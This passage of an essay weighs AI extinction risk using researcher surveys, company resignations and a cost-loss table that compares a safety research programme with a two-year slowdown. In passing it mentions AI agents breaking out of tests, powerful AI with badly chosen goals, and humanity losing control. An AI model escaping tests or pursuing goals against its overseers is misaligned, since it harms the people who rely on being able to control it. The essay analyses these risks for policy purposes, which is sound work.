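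This is a better objection than the one Price attributes to *Nature*, because it concerns the cost of the response, not whether the subject is respectable. But the comparison with asteroids supports it only if the chance of extinction by AI is about as small. Kent discusses an estimate of about one in a billion per year for extinction by asteroid. Richards and colleagues give no figure for AI. If "extremely unlikely" means 1 in 1,000 over a century, the risk from AI is still about ten thousand times greater than the risk from asteroids.

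They also suspect that most AI researchers don't believe in the danger, because researchers who did would want to stop their work or put it under strict government control. More recent surveys are mixed. In December 2024, 34% of the researchers in AI Impacts' survey were most optimistic about a future with faster progress, and another 34% about one with slower progress. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the researchers in a newer survey favour slowing or stopping the most advanced development. Researchers can also believe in the danger and stay in the field. Nanda says he would leave if he did not think his own work reduced the risk.

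The suspicion about companies' motives deserves some weight. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind, another of the people Palisade interviewed, tells viewers to be suspicious of her because an AI laboratory pays her. But a wish to attract investors doesn't explain the AI Impacts results well, since most of the researchers probably had no stake in the leading companies. It also doesn't explain why Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused both Anthropic and OpenAI, where he had also worked, of gambling with people's lives.

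Worry about extinction does not seem to crowd out other worries among AI researchers. In the AI Impacts survey, 83% said that AI making it easier to spread false information was a substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years, and 46% said the same of a powerful AI with badly chosen goals. In a separate survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers, only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. These results are compatible with the 10% estimate, because someone can think a disaster is too likely to ignore and still expect other problems first. They do not show how governments divide their attention, which is what worries Richards and colleagues.

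Some work also serves both purposes. A method for stopping agents from breaking out of a test would protect companies from being hacked this year and might help prevent something much worse later. In the AI Impacts survey, 72% of researchers wanted more research on AI safety, more than twice as many as wanted slower progress.

### What to spend and what to give up

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the economist Charles Jones begins with COVID-19. He estimates that the United States gave up about 4% of a year's economic output in response to a virus that threatened to kill about 0.3% of the population. Many experts think AI poses at least as great a risk over the next decade, so a similar effort might be justified.

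The value of a statistical life leads to the same conclusion. At $10 million per life, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than annual US output per person. Jones builds a model in which spending reduces the danger, and finds that in most versions it is best to spend at least 1% of output every year, or about $300 billion for the United States. He gets this result even when he gives no weight to future generations.

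The comparison with COVID-19 has a weakness. In 2020 people knew that the virus was killing people and that staying apart would slow it down, but nobody knows how much a billion dollars of AI safety research reduces the chance of extinction. Jones has to make assumptions about this. If the money achieves almost nothing, even a large risk cannot justify spending it.

Under the cost-loss rule, the case for acting depends heavily on the choice of response. Suppose that the lives of all 8 billion people are valued at $1 million each, or $8,000 trillion in total. The value per person is well below the American figure because most of the world is much poorer. Suppose also that a research programme costs $20 billion and removes one hundredth of the risk.

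A slowdown would require people to give up far more. Suppose that delaying advanced AI for two years reduces income by $10 trillion and leads to 10 million deaths that better medicine would have prevented. If each life is valued at $1 million, the total cost is $20 trillion. Suppose also that the delay gives researchers time to remove a tenth of the risk. The table shows the expected loss that each response would avert.

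| Chance of extinction by AI | Research programme (costs $20 billion) | Slowdown (costs $20 trillion) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | $8 billion | $80 billion |
| 0.1% | $80 billion | $800 billion |
| 1% | $800 billion | $8 trillion |
| 10% | $8 trillion | $80 trillion |

The research is worth its cost if the probability of extinction is above 0.025%, or 1 in 4,000. LeCun, whose estimate is lower, could reasonably oppose it, but someone who accepts a residual probability of 1 in 1,000 should support it. The slowdown is worth its cost only above 2.5%, so it should be favoured by someone who accepts the researchers' median but not by someone who believes 1%. Even if half of the researchers' 10% consists of futures in which people lose control but survive, the remaining 5% is enough to justify the slowdown.

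Another reader of Hanania's article argued that a 2% chance of extinction and a 17% chance call for very similar policies. With these numbers, that is true of the research but not of the slowdown, because 2% is slightly too low to justify a slowdown and 17% is almost seven times what is needed.

The conclusion about the slowdown also depends on how well the slowdown works. If it removed only a hundredth of the risk, the probability of extinction would have to be above 25% to justify it. A slowdown might even increase the risk, because if careful companies stopped and a careless one carried on, the careless one might build the most powerful system. In that case, no probability of extinction could justify the policy. Cappelen and colleagues call AI development a race that no single competitor can stop, and say that a ban would need the agreement of the whole world.

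The benefits lost in a slowdown are also tied to the danger. If AI is an ordinary technology, a delay costs much less than $20 trillion, but it also prevents much less harm. The abilities that would let an AI system cure diseases might also let it create new ones. It is therefore inconsistent to estimate the benefits from the most optimistic forecast of AI's capabilities and the danger from the most sceptical one.

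If we count the 10^17 future people in Kent's estimate, the loss is more than ten million times greater than in the table, and the slowdown is worthwhile even at LeCun's figure. But then the slowdown's effects on every other threat to humanity matter just as much. If AI would help to prevent an engineered pandemic, for example, a two-year delay could raise the chance of extinction by pandemic while lowering the chance of extinction by AI.

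In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for the industry to slow AI development, and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed. Irving thinks this is not enough. He says that the companies exaggerate how much they need one another's cooperation, and that any of them could stop. Whether he is right depends partly on how likely disaster is and partly on what the other companies would do if one stopped, a question none of the surveys covered.
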